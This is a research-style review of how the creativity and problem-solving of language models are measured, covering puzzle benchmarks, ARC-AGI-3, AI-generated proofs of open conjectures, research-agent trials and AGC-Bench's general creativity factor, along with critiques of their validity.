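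The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 76.0% of the puzzles in English and 85.7% in Russian. GPT-4.1 solved 25.0% in English, although it scores 82% on MMLU-Pro in data published by Schapiro and colleagues. The two scores are not directly comparable, because MMLU-Pro questions come with up to ten answer options, unlike these puzzles. A comparison within one model is more informative. GPT-5.4 solved 21.0% of the English puzzles with thinking off and 53.5% with medium effort. Its stored knowledge was the same both times, so knowledge alone cannot explain the score, though thinking may also help a model recall what it knows.

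Ismayilzada and colleagues did not test people, but they point out that each question in the original game was answered by at least one expert team. The questions are therefore solvable, but no single team answered them all, so the human score to compare with 76% is unknown.

To test whether the creative leap itself makes the puzzles hard, the researchers set aside 352 questions that needed only facts. In English, every model scored 6 to 17 percentage points lower on the creative questions than on the factual ones, even after the researchers balanced the two groups for difficulty. This is fairly good evidence that the puzzles require something beyond recall. But GPT-4o sorted the questions, and its agreement with two human annotators was only moderate (0.55 after correction for chance), so each group probably contains some questions that belong in the other.

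### Published puzzles and memory

The puzzles come from a public database, so models may have seen them in training. Ismayilzada and colleagues tested this on the 580 puzzles that Gemini 3.1 Pro had solved in Russian but not in English. They had GPT-4o make three slightly reworded versions of each puzzle and asked Gemini to pick out the original. Models often favour certain answer letters, so the researchers first ran the quiz without the original to see which letters Gemini tended to avoid, then put the original under one of those. Gemini picked the original 73% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

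This suggests, as Ismayilzada and colleagues conclude, that the questions were in Gemini's training data. But the original might also have stood out because a person wrote it and a model had altered the others. A control group of questions too new to be in the training data would have separated the two explanations. The result also does not show that Gemini had memorized the answers.

Translation is another possible reason for the better Russian scores. In one puzzle, the solver must name something that convinces film viewers D'Artagnan is in the right, and that "Barbarossa" also was. The answer is a close-up. The Russian phrase for a close-up literally means "large plan", which also describes the German plan to invade the Soviet Union, but the English word doesn't fit this second clue. Gemini 3 Flash worked out the Russian pun but was marked wrong for answering "plan".

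Test designers can keep the questions secret to help prevent models from memorizing the answers, but then outsiders cannot inspect the questions for faults like this one. Designers can also change the task so that a memorized answer is no longer correct.

### Banning the usual solution

In *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity*, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a collection called NeoCoder from programming problems on the contest site Codeforces, and repeatedly banned the technique a model had just used. Suppose the problem is to check whether a list of numbers contains a duplicate. A model's first program compares every number with every other in two nested loops. The tester bans nested loops, so the model sorts the list and compares neighbours. The tester then bans sorting, so the model goes through the list once, storing each number and stopping when it meets one it has already stored.

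All three programs would pass the same automatic tests, so the tester can check correctness without knowing the solution in advance. To measure novelty, Lu and colleagues compared the techniques in each program with those in human solutions to the same problem. A program earned full credit only if it worked, avoided the banned techniques and used a technique that none of the human solutions used. GPT-4 did best of the models they tested but did worse than the human programmers.

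CreativeMath is a similar test in mathematics. In *Assessing the Creativity of LLMs in Proposing Novel Solutions to Mathematical Problems*, Ye, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave models contest problems, from middle school to olympiad level, with some known solutions, and asked for a different one. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now several generations old, was the most successful at finding new solutions.

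Novelty is harder to check in mathematics than in code. To add the numbers from 1 to 100, a student can pair the first with the last, the second with the second-last and so on, which makes 50 pairs that each sum to 101. Another student draws the numbers as a staircase of blocks, fits an upside-down copy on top to form a 100-by-101 rectangle, and halves its area. The second solution is arguably the same idea in pictures, although it looks new. A program cannot determine whether two solutions share an idea, and Ye and colleagues relied on language models as judges.

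In both tests, a solution counts as "new" if it is absent from a particular list. Sorting a list to find duplicates is a standard textbook method, so a model that is banned from using another method can simply recall this one. The score is useful evidence that the model has more than one method available, but it doesn't show that the model invented any of them.

### Reliable marking and fewer right answers

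In *Universe of Thoughts*, Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani (2025) describe how tightening a task's constraints makes it easier to assess whether solutions are useful, but leaves less room for originality because fewer solutions are admissible. As a compromise, they set loosely constrained design problems, such as devising a traffic policy for a one-lane bridge, and had ten doctoral students and a model rate the answers, so the scores again depended on judges.

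CreativityBench, by Qian and colleagues, measures a real ability, matching the properties of objects to a goal, but by this report's definitions it is mostly convergent thinking. To make each answer unique, the generator discards a task if another use of an object would be preferable, and one of its four criteria is how typical or common the use is. The keyed solution is therefore the most sensible of the unusual ones, and a solver with a stranger idea that also works gets no credit.

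The same is true of the quiz puzzles and the Remote Associates Test. Ismayilzada and colleagues say that they assess the reasoning needed to reach an answer, not the answer's originality. But their score depends only on the answer, as it does for AGIEval's contest problems.

A task with strict conditions can still have more than one solution. A programming test can require exactly the right output and still accept any program that produces it. An escape room can accept any sequence of actions that opens the door. Comparing solutions with a stored answer narrows a test, as it does with exam questions. Checking directly whether a solution meets the goal is usually possible only where a computer can run it, which is why so many of these tests use code and games. A plan to cut open a parcel with a key, for example, can currently be checked this way only by building a simulator or trying it on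 a parcel.

### Changing the alphabet

Letter-string analogies are small enough to rewrite completely. In one example, "abc" changes to "abd", and the solver has to change "efg" in the same way. Most people answer "efh", because the last letter moves one step along the alphabet. Models' training data contains a lot of text in alphabetical order, so a model might answer correctly because it is familiar with the sequence rather than because it grasps the rule.

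Lewis and Mitchell (2024) therefore changed the alphabet in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Suppose the tester swaps h and m and shows the solver the new order, which runs "e f g m i j k l h n". The letter after g is now m, so the answer becomes "efm". The rule is the same, but a solver who relies on the old order will answer "efh". BIG-Bench Extra Hard later used a similar trick in its sorting task.

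People did well with both kinds of alphabet. The three GPT models, the latest of which was GPT-4, did much worse with the altered ones. The drop in a model's score between the two kinds is more informative than either score alone.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu, whose earlier results Lewis and Mitchell had questioned, replied that the models had trouble with counting along an unfamiliar list, rather than with seeing the analogy. When GPT-4 could write and run code to do the counting, it solved the altered problems about as well as people did. If they are right, Lewis and Mitchell found a real weakness but misidentified it as a failure of analogy.

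More recent work also suggests that models can act against familiar patterns. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) gave models, including GPT-4o, the rules of invented languages that contradict ordinary usage, without any examples. The models generally moved towards what the rules required. Some translations matched the answer key exactly, while others failed badly. The results show that such rule-following exists, which is all the study set out to show. As in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, though, the instructions state the rules, so the solver does not have to discover them.

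### Chollet's argument and the ARC-AGI series

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that we should measure how efficiently a system turns its experience and built-in knowledge into skill at tasks it was not prepared for, rather than its skill at a given task. A developer can produce almost any level of skill at a task by supplying enough training data or building the method into the program. If two people play a card game equally well, one after a single evening and the other after ten years, the first is more likely to pick up the next game quickly.

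On this view, an MMLU score is uninformative because it measures skill at a known kind of task and doesn't account for how much training that skill took.

Chollet's alternative was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of small coloured grids and has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be, for example, that every enclosed area turns yellow. The solver then applies the rule to a new grid and must get every cell right. The puzzles require no knowledge beyond basic ideas such as objects and counting, and the organisers keep the final test puzzles secret.

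According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20% until 2024, when the best competition entry reached 55.5%. ARC-AGI-2 combined several rules in one puzzle, and the winning score in 2025 was 24.03%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in the results released on 4 December 2026, and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%.

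A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard. It must have had very little of the knowledge that MMLU tests, so progress on these puzzles evidently doesn't require it. But a developer who builds a system for one puzzle format is supplying skill in the way Chollet warned about, even if each puzzle is new.

The third version, from March 2026, gives the model much less information. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions. It is not told what the cells represent, what the actions do or what the goal is. The model has to find these things out by acting, and later levels combine them in harder puzzles. This test comes closer than any other here to problem-solving as this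 report defines it, because even the goal is not given. Any route to the end of a level counts as success.

The score rewards short routes. As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, the tester divides the number of actions in a human baseline by the number that the model used, and squares the result:

level score = (human actions / model actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25% and a model that takes 100 scores 1%. A model that beats the baseline can score at most 115%. The baseline comes from people playing for the first time, and people have solved every game.

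When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best verified score for a frontier model was 0.51%. Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model at the time, scores 89% on MMLU-Pro. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had raised the ARC-AGI-3 record only to 7.78%, which puzzled its developer, OpenAI. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) points out that the same model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open problem in mathematics.

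Part of the explanation was the harness, the software that passes observations to the model and keeps its records. In the organisers' standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tripled when the model could also keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and plan with it. Their system scored about 99% on the 25 public games. This is less impressive than it sounds, because they reran low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better result, and because anyone can study the public games.

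The newest models have done about as well on the games that the organisers keep private. The table gives scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, and Faisal's December report. The provider adapter is a harness that preserves a model's reasoning between moves.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
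| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the standard harness, 81.2%. In the September tests, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the series, observed the model turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to keep track of them.

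These results are strong evidence that the best models can now solve problems without being given a method, at least in small, rule-governed worlds. They also show that the earlier scores near zero were partly due to poor record-keeping. The adapter arguably gives a fairer comparison with people, since a person playing a game remembers why they made their last move, but the standard harness is fairer for comparing companies.

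It is less clear whether the models are efficient in Chollet's sense. The score counts actions inside a game but not earlier training, and developers had months to prepare models for this style of game. The score also leaves out computing, and the run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 hidden games. Some of the difficulty may also have come from visual perception rather than reasoning. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt the logic of five of the games in short strings of text to find out how much, though some of the puzzles were too spatial to convert exactly.

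ARC-AGI-3 went from almost unsolved to nearly saturated in about six months, at least with the adapter. It briefly separated models with similar MMLU-Pro scores, but soon it won't separate the best ones. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones.

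## Models at work on research and unsolved problems

The designer of a puzzle usually knows a solution, so a tester can rarely rule out that the puzzle, or one much like it, was in a model's training data. Nobody knows the answer to an open research problem, so a model that proves an open conjecture cannot have memorised the proof or been given the method. Open problems therefore require problem-solving in the strictest sense, but the results are hard to mark, especially when a model proposes an idea rather than a proof.

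### Research ideas before and after the work

In LiveIdeaBench, a model must propose research ideas from a single scientific keyword. *Evaluating LLMs' Divergent Thinking Capabilities for Scientific Idea Generation with Minimal Context* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 40 models this way, with 1,180 keywords from 22 fields. A changing panel of language models scores the ideas for originality, feasibility, fluency, flexibility and clarity. Scores on tests of general capability predicted the results poorly. Schapiro and colleagues likewise found a correlation of only 0.18 between LiveIdeaBench and MMLU-Pro.

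The low correlation might mean that having scientific ideas is a separate ability, but noise in the panel's scores would also lower the correlation. There is some reason to doubt model judges on this task. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier work reporting that models reviewing papers focus on technical validity and emphasize novelty less than expert reviewers do.

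Expert judges also have trouble evaluating unexecuted ideas. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si and colleagues recruited over 100 natural language processing researchers to write ideas and to review ideas without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the model was part of a system that looked up related papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. The reviewers judged the model's ideas more novel than the experts' and slightly less feasible.

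Si and colleagues then tested those judgments in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025). Forty-three expert researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea, and reviewers scored the finished projects. The table shows how the average scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, changed from the idea to the finished project.

| Quality | Change for model ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
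| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before anyone ran an experiment, reviewers expected the models' ideas to work better, scoring them 6.00 for effectiveness against 4.83 for the human ideas. Once reviewers had seen the results, the models' apparent lead disappeared, with scores of 4.13 for their ideas and 4.78 for the human ones. That final difference is not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that the human ideas were better.

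The ideas came from models that are now about two years old, and newer ones may well do better. The finding about reviewers is more likely to hold. Even the novelty score for the models' ideas fell by a point after the experiments were run, although running an experiment does not make an idea less new. So the first reviewers were probably responding in part to how novel the proposals sounded. LiveIdeaBench relies on the same kind of judgment, made by models, about ideas nobody has tried.

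### Proofs of open problems

Mathematics avoids much of this trouble because people can check a proof without judging how promising it is. Lean, a programming language for proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. People still have to check that the statement in Lean means the same as the conjecture, but this is much less work than checking the proof.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. It concerns waves, which can focus sharply at one instant but are much less concentrated when averaged over time. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The conjecture implies the famous Kakeya conjecture, which is about the dimension of any set that contains a unit line segment in every direction. Hong Wang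 and Joshua Zahl settled the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025, and OpenAI's result settles it in every dimension.

According to 爱范儿's *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (2026), a Chinese news report, the model introduced a new auxiliary differential equation for the proof. It produced the proof in ordinary mathematical language on 18 October, and a Lean version followed the next day.

It is easier to see what was new in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, because an expert on the problem described it. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, finding an answer even slightly better than a standard method's is as hard as the hardest problems in a large class called NP. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked towards a proof for years, and Aaronson (2026) published Moshkovitz's first reactions to OpenAI's proof in *The Mathocalypse*.

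Proofs in this area often use a code, which turns a short message into a much longer, redundant one so that a test can detect errors by reading only a few symbols. Moshkovitz wrote that the new proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", built recursively and unlike the codes specialists already had. But Moshkovitz found the paper almost impossible to read without help from an AI model, and suspected that a more natural proof might exist.

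If creativity means producing something both novel and appropriate to the task, this proof is creative. Lean confirms that the proof is correct, and a specialist who knew the earlier attempts did not recognise its central device. This is more direct evidence of creativity than any exam score or word-association test provides.

Other results owe more to existing ideas. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) discusses a theorem from the same release about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how evenly the prime numbers are spaced. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the relevant zeros have real part 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none of them has a real part above 7/8, whereas earlier mathematicians had excluded only a thin, narrowing region. The paper presenting the proof contains a new sieve (a tool for counting primes), but describes its contribution as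 making two existing methods compatible. One mathematician said that nobody had imagined proving such a result without also proving the full hypothesis. So a proof can surprise experts even when many of its parts are familiar, and combining old ideas is a common form of creativity.

A proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis followed in November. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove a generalised version, with 17.4 million lines of Lean.

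Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different. The question comes down to a comparison between two formulas. For a 2 × 2 table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n table, the number of additions and multiplications needed for the determinant grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The permanent needs more than any fixed power. In the bounds that Aaronson (2026) gives in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, with c standing for some positive constant, the number of operations is at least

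Anthropic: exp(c(log n)^(4/3))

OpenAI: exp(c(log n)^(5/4))

Since nᵏ equals exp(k log n), both bounds eventually exceed every power of n. Two companies were able to do this, which suggests that the ability isn't limited to a single unusual system.

### The medallists' objection

Twenty-five Fields Medal winners published a declaration on 11 September 2026, before any of these results came out but after AI had solved other major problems. The declaration calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goals of mathematics, conceptual understanding and insight. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) gives the full text.

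The argument is close to one about construct validity. People could not solve a famous problem without new insight, so a solution was a sure sign of it. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the work until a student could learn it from a textbook. The medallists object that AI companies rush to announce solutions without isolating the new methods or properly citing earlier work. If solutions no longer bring understanding, the number of solved problems is no longer a good measure of mathematical progress. A test that is valid for people can be invalid for language models, as may be the case with the Divergent Association Task.

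Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that standards of understanding have always changed. The human-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen accepts that it may take many people to interpret an AI system's output, but sees this as another change in those standards.

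OpenAI has since moved somewhat closer to the medallists' position. For the October announcement, it described its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

People can sometimes build on these results quickly. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result innovative and reported that human mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks. It is much less certain that anyone will do the same with 17.4 million lines of Lean.

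The declaration accepts that models can solve major outstanding problems in many fields and refers to "AI-conceived ideas", so it does not deny that models are creative. The dispute is over what the task is. An unreadable proof is appropriate if the task is to establish whether a conjecture is true, but it is only a start if the task is to help people understand why the conjecture is true.

### Tests on AI research

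Most research has no equivalent of Lean. In machine learning, for example, a researcher has to choose experiments, pay for them and decide whether a small improvement is real. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is designed to measure this judgment separately from programming skill. The model under test describes each experiment to a second model, which writes the code, runs it and reports back. The eight tasks include choosing training data and fine-tuning a model. Each run has 40 hours of computing time on one H100, a powerful AI chip, and can last up to 120 hours in total.

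The researchers recruited 24 human experts, had at least two attempt each task under the same conditions, and took the best attempt as the standard. The main measure is

compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time

for reaching the same score. If the best expert needed all 40 hours and the model reached the expert's final score in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts, mostly because people need salaries.

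Exam scores barely reflect such differences. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 87% on MMLU-Pro in Schapiro and colleagues' data, and Claude Opus 5 scores about 92% on Vals AI's leaderboard. On the four TasteVal tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn compare the two models, their multipliers were 0.14 and 1.12, an eightfold difference. The MMLU-Pro figures come from different testers, but no plausible adjustment for that would make a gap of a few points comparable to an eightfold difference.

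TasteVal's average depends heavily on which eight tasks went into it, because multipliers on individual tasks often differ by factors of ten or more. Every task also comes with a fast, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When the researchers hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the multipliers of Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 roughly halved, although with so few tasks neither drop was statistically significant. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

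Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model label 540 of the models' final submissions by how new their methods were. Many followed existing recipes or combined published components, and some changed a component's structure. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and none of the experts' submissions did either. The lack of new components is therefore weak evidence that models only recombine what they know. With 40 hours on one chip and a clear score to improve, inventing something may not be the best strategy.

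*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents a much more open task. Each agent received the central question of an unpublished paper, and the people who had written the paper graded the result. Kirgis and colleagues, who ran the study, call this a shadow evaluation. It has clear advantages over submitting machine-written papers to a conference, where reviewers are overworked and their verdicts vary a great deal. The graders have spent months on the question, and the agent can't look up the answer.

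The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing for each of two papers. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the papers' research questions, and the original authors unambiguously rejected both results. Those authors had just answered the same questions and may have judged a different approach harshly, and two papers are a very small sample. Still, unlike a typical benchmark, the study tested whether agents could both decide what would count as an answer and carry out the steps.

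Current models may produce proofs yet fail at these tasks because mathematics suits them unusually well. A model can check an argument cheaply and try again many times, while a machine learning experiment takes hours and gives a noisy result. Developers have probably also trained models more heavily on mathematics because correct answers are easy to reward. Nobody has tested these explanations directly.

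### Open-world evaluations

The shadow evaluations are open-world evaluations, a term that *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor et al., 2026) uses for trials of agents on long, complex, real-world tasks. Earlier examples include rebuilding substantial pieces of production software and coordinating teams of agents over several days. The paper also introduces the CRUX project, which runs such trials regularly.

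They argue that because a benchmark needs many tasks that a program can grade, its makers leave out work that takes days or has no agreed measure of success. Much the same selection removed free writing from MMLU and essays from AGIEval. An agent could therefore gain an important ability that no benchmark detects. A single careful trial might reveal it while companies and governments still have time to prepare.

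Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that these trials are easy to dismiss as unscientific. One or two tasks are too few to calculate a useful average or rank ten models. But a tester can read one long attempt closely and find where it went wrong. Kirgis and colleagues did this and found that their agents managed the engineering but not the research question, which a score of zero out of two would not have shown.

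### Failure rates, cost and human steering

Results on open problems can establish very well that a model has an ability, since one correct proof is enough to show it and one failure doesn't rule it out. But they provide little evidence of how often a user could rely on that ability.

Leech and colleagues collected some of the missing figures for OpenAI's release of 6 October. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372 of them, including Unique Games, a success rate of 9.3%. By OpenAI's count, 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it was given. By 10 October the company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at the frontier of mathematics.

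A 6% success rate on major open problems is remarkable, because few mathematicians solve even one in a career. But someone who saw only the published proofs might expect the model to solve the next problem too, even though it usually fails.

An agent with the same 9.3% chance of success on any one research question would fail on two independent questions about 82% of the time (0.907²). The two rejections in the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues therefore do not rule out an ability that would look impressive if someone ran 4,000 attempts and published the successes. They are strong evidence against an agent that succeeds most of the time, since one with a 90% success rate would fail both questions only 1% of the time.

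The cost of each published result is also misleading if it leaves out failed attempts. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each published result took between $100 and $1,000 of computing. If the failed attempts cost about the same, OpenAI spent nearly 11 times as much for each success (4,000/372), or between $1,100 and $11,000. This is still cheap for research mathematics. The estimate also leaves out the zeta function result, which, according to OpenAI, did not come from its standard procedure and probably took far more computing.

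Outsiders know least about how much people steered the models. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the 372 results, along with a condensed summary of the model's attempts on each. For most of the results, nobody outside the company can tell whether the prompt only stated the conjecture, leaving the whole method to the model, or supplied part of the solution by suggesting a promising technique.

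People also chose the problems. Mathematicians had already decided that these conjectures were worth proving and had stated them precisely, which is itself creative work. It is hard to test whether models can judge what is worth doing, because experienced people disagree about it. Anthropic built a benchmark from AI safety researchers' preferences within 92 pairs of research proposals, and estimates that human researchers agree with its answer key only 77% of the time. Because the key is based on preferences, a model with excellent but unusual judgment would score badly.

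*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) left the choice of question to a coding agent, which wrote five papers without research input from people. Model reviewers rated the papers favourable or borderline for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty and generality. People still had some influence, because in development runs the kind of research the agent produced changed with the one or two sentences assigning it an area.

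## Test batteries for creativity and general ability, and the evidence for them

Trials on open problems can show that a model has an ability, but they are too few and too expensive for comparing dozens of models. A test battery is better suited to that purpose. It tests several abilities and reports a separate score for each, so a high score in one area does not obscure a low score in another. These scores are useful only if there is evidence that each test measures the ability it is named after.

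### HELM and BIG-bench

The first large collections of tests for language models covered many tasks but had little such evidence. BIG-bench, the parent of BBH, had 204 tasks. Stanford's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), released in 2022, ran many models on the same tasks under the same conditions, and reported qualities such as robustness and bias alongside accuracy. Using the same tasks and conditions fixed a problem, since developers had been testing their models on different tasks in different ways. But a long list of tasks doesn't show which abilities the tasks measure, or how many. When Burnell and colleagues later looked for abilities in HELM's scores, they had only 29 models and found three factors whose names are debatable.

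Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that pooling many benchmarks into a very large collection widens the range of question difficulty, which helps to separate strong models from weak ones. But they note that the average score then no longer isolates any one ability.

### From 3,101 papers to 67 datasets

AGC-Bench, whose software follows HELM's design, is the largest attempt to do the same for creativity. Beaty and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that writes good stories also comes up with good jokes, metaphors and scientific ideas. They couldn't tell from earlier benchmarks because each used its own prompts, scoring and models.

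The researchers started with 3,101 papers from 2018 to 2025. GPT-4.1 screened the titles and abstracts and kept 683. Another model confirmed that 431 of these had public code or data, and 283 remained after human review. Those papers yielded 497 distinct benchmarks. The first release includes 78 of them, 11 of which use images. All the published results come from the other 67, which cover brainstorming, problem-solving, science and mathematics, stories, figurative language and humour. The search was thorough, but the final selection favours benchmarks that a program can run cheaply.

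It also favours benchmarks that a program can mark. Of the 78 benchmarks, 58 use a formula as their main score, 19 use a model judge and one uses embedding distance. Some of the formulas suit open-ended work, but others check for an exact match with a reference answer or count the words a response shares with a reference text. An original metaphor might share no words with the reference. The selection rules also admitted tasks in which a model only rates creative work, so part of the score may reflect recognising creativity rather than producing it.

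Beaty and colleagues tested 83 models, mostly on 50 items per dataset and with extended reasoning off by default. To combine scores on different scales, they converted each one to a z-score, the number of standard deviations it is above or below the average for all 83 models. If the average on a humour test is 60 with a standard deviation of 10, a model that scores 70 has a z-score of 1. A model's composite is the average of its z-scores, so it depends on which other models are tested. Adding a group of strong models would lower the other models' composites.

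Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest composite score, 0.80, followed by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, though newer models have appeared since. No model led in every domain. Kimi K2.5 was first in problem-solving but did not reach the top five in any other domain.

### A general factor of creativity

Beaty and colleagues averaged each model's scores within each of the six domains, then ran a factor analysis on the averages. The first factor captured 81.5% of the total variance (4.89 of six units, one per domain), and no other factor captured more than 0.47 units. All six domains had loadings between 0.87 and 0.94 on the first factor. Beaty and colleagues call this factor *C*, by analogy with *g*.

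If every pair of domains had the same correlation r, the first factor would capture 1 + 5r units. It captures 4.89, so r would be 0.78. A model's score for humour is therefore a good guide to its score for figurative language.

The factor explained 73.6% of the variance when the researchers used only the datasets scored by formula, and 85.5% when they used only those scored by model judges, so it does not depend on one scoring method. Dropping the story datasets, the largest group, made almost no difference. The six sets of scores clearly rise and fall together, but the reason is harder to establish.

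### Creativity or general capability

Beaty and colleagues conclude that the factor is related to knowledge and reasoning but separable from both. The table gives the composite's rank correlations with several other measures.

| Measure | Correlation with the composite | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Coding Index | 0.78 | 69 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 0.77 | 74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.76 | 75 |
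| Total number of parameters | 0.69 | 42 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.62 | 57 |
| Letter-string analogies with altered alphabets | 0.55 | 82 |
| Artificial Analysis Math Index | 0.53 | 53 |

The paper's main text bases its argument on the figures for MMLU-Pro and the letter strings, which are among the lowest. But the Intelligence Index, which pools tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and agentic work, correlates with the composite about as strongly as two creative domains correlate with each other on average.

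That comparison is slightly biased against AGC-Bench, because a composite of 67 datasets is less noisy than the score for one domain. With loadings of about 0.90, a single domain would probably correlate with the index at around 0.77 × 0.90, or 0.70. Even so, humour scores would correlate with general capability (0.70) almost as strongly as with figurative language scores (0.78), which is weak discriminant validity.

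Among the 42 open models with published parameter counts, size alone predicted the composite at least as well as MMLU-Pro did, although the two figures come from different sets of models. But many newer models use only some of their parameters for each word they produce, and the number of these active parameters correlated with the composite at only 0.37.

The obvious check is to remove the effects of general capability and model size from the six domain scores and see whether one factor still dominates. Beaty and colleagues removed only the effect of the letter-string scores, and the factor still explained 76.8% of the variance. But the letter-string scores correlate at 0.55 with the composite, so they share only about 30% of its variance, and removing their effect leaves most of it in place. None of the robustness checks on the factor removes the effect of MMLU-Pro, the Intelligence Index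 or model size.

The published figures allow a rough estimate for the index. If it correlates with every domain at 0.70, removing it would lower the average correlation between domains to

(0.78 − 0.70²) / (1 − 0.70²) = 0.57

One factor would still capture about 64% of the remaining variance. So *C* probably doesn't just measure the same thing as the Intelligence Index, though differences in model size, release date or training could explain much of what is left.

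One external test did control for knowledge and reasoning. Beaty and colleagues had the models rate 1,862 responses that people had already rated for creativity. Models with higher composite scores agreed more closely with the human ratings, with a correlation of 0.66 across 74 models. Controlling for the reasoning and knowledge tests reduced the correlation to 0.34, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.53. AGC-Bench therefore adds some information about creativity that those tests don't provide. However, this external test measured skill at judging creative work, which doesn't always come with skill at producing it.

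### Telling a model to be creative

A test of creativity should respond more to a request for creativity than to a change in something else. Beaty and colleagues gave 18 models the same tasks twice, once with an instruction to be creative and once with an instruction to be effective. In a separate experiment, they switched extended reasoning on and off in ten models. They measured both effects as

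d = average change in score / standard deviation of the changes

The creative instruction had an effect of 1.40, and reasoning an effect of 0.34. Beaty and colleagues take this as evidence that the benchmark tracks creativity rather than reasoning.

However, d depends on how consistent a change is as well as how large it is. For example, if the creative instruction raised scores by 0.14 on average, and the changes had a standard deviation of 0.10, d would be 1.40. If reasoning raised scores by 0.34 on average, but with a standard deviation of 1.00, d would be only 0.34, although the average gain would be more than twice as large. The reported effects show that the creative instruction worked more consistently across models, but not necessarily that it changed scores more. With only ten models, d for reasoning could also plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.3 to 1.0.

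The choice of measure is a bigger problem. The experiments used five tasks, including alternative uses for objects, metaphors and short stories, rather than the 67 datasets, and a program used embeddings to score the answers for novelty and diversity. A model told to be creative about a brick can raise such a score just by moving further from the usual vocabulary of bricks, much as models scored higher on the Divergent Association Task (DAT) when told to maximise their score. Model judges accepted 99.4% of the answers as valid, so the models were not writing nonsense, but their answers could still be poor ideas.

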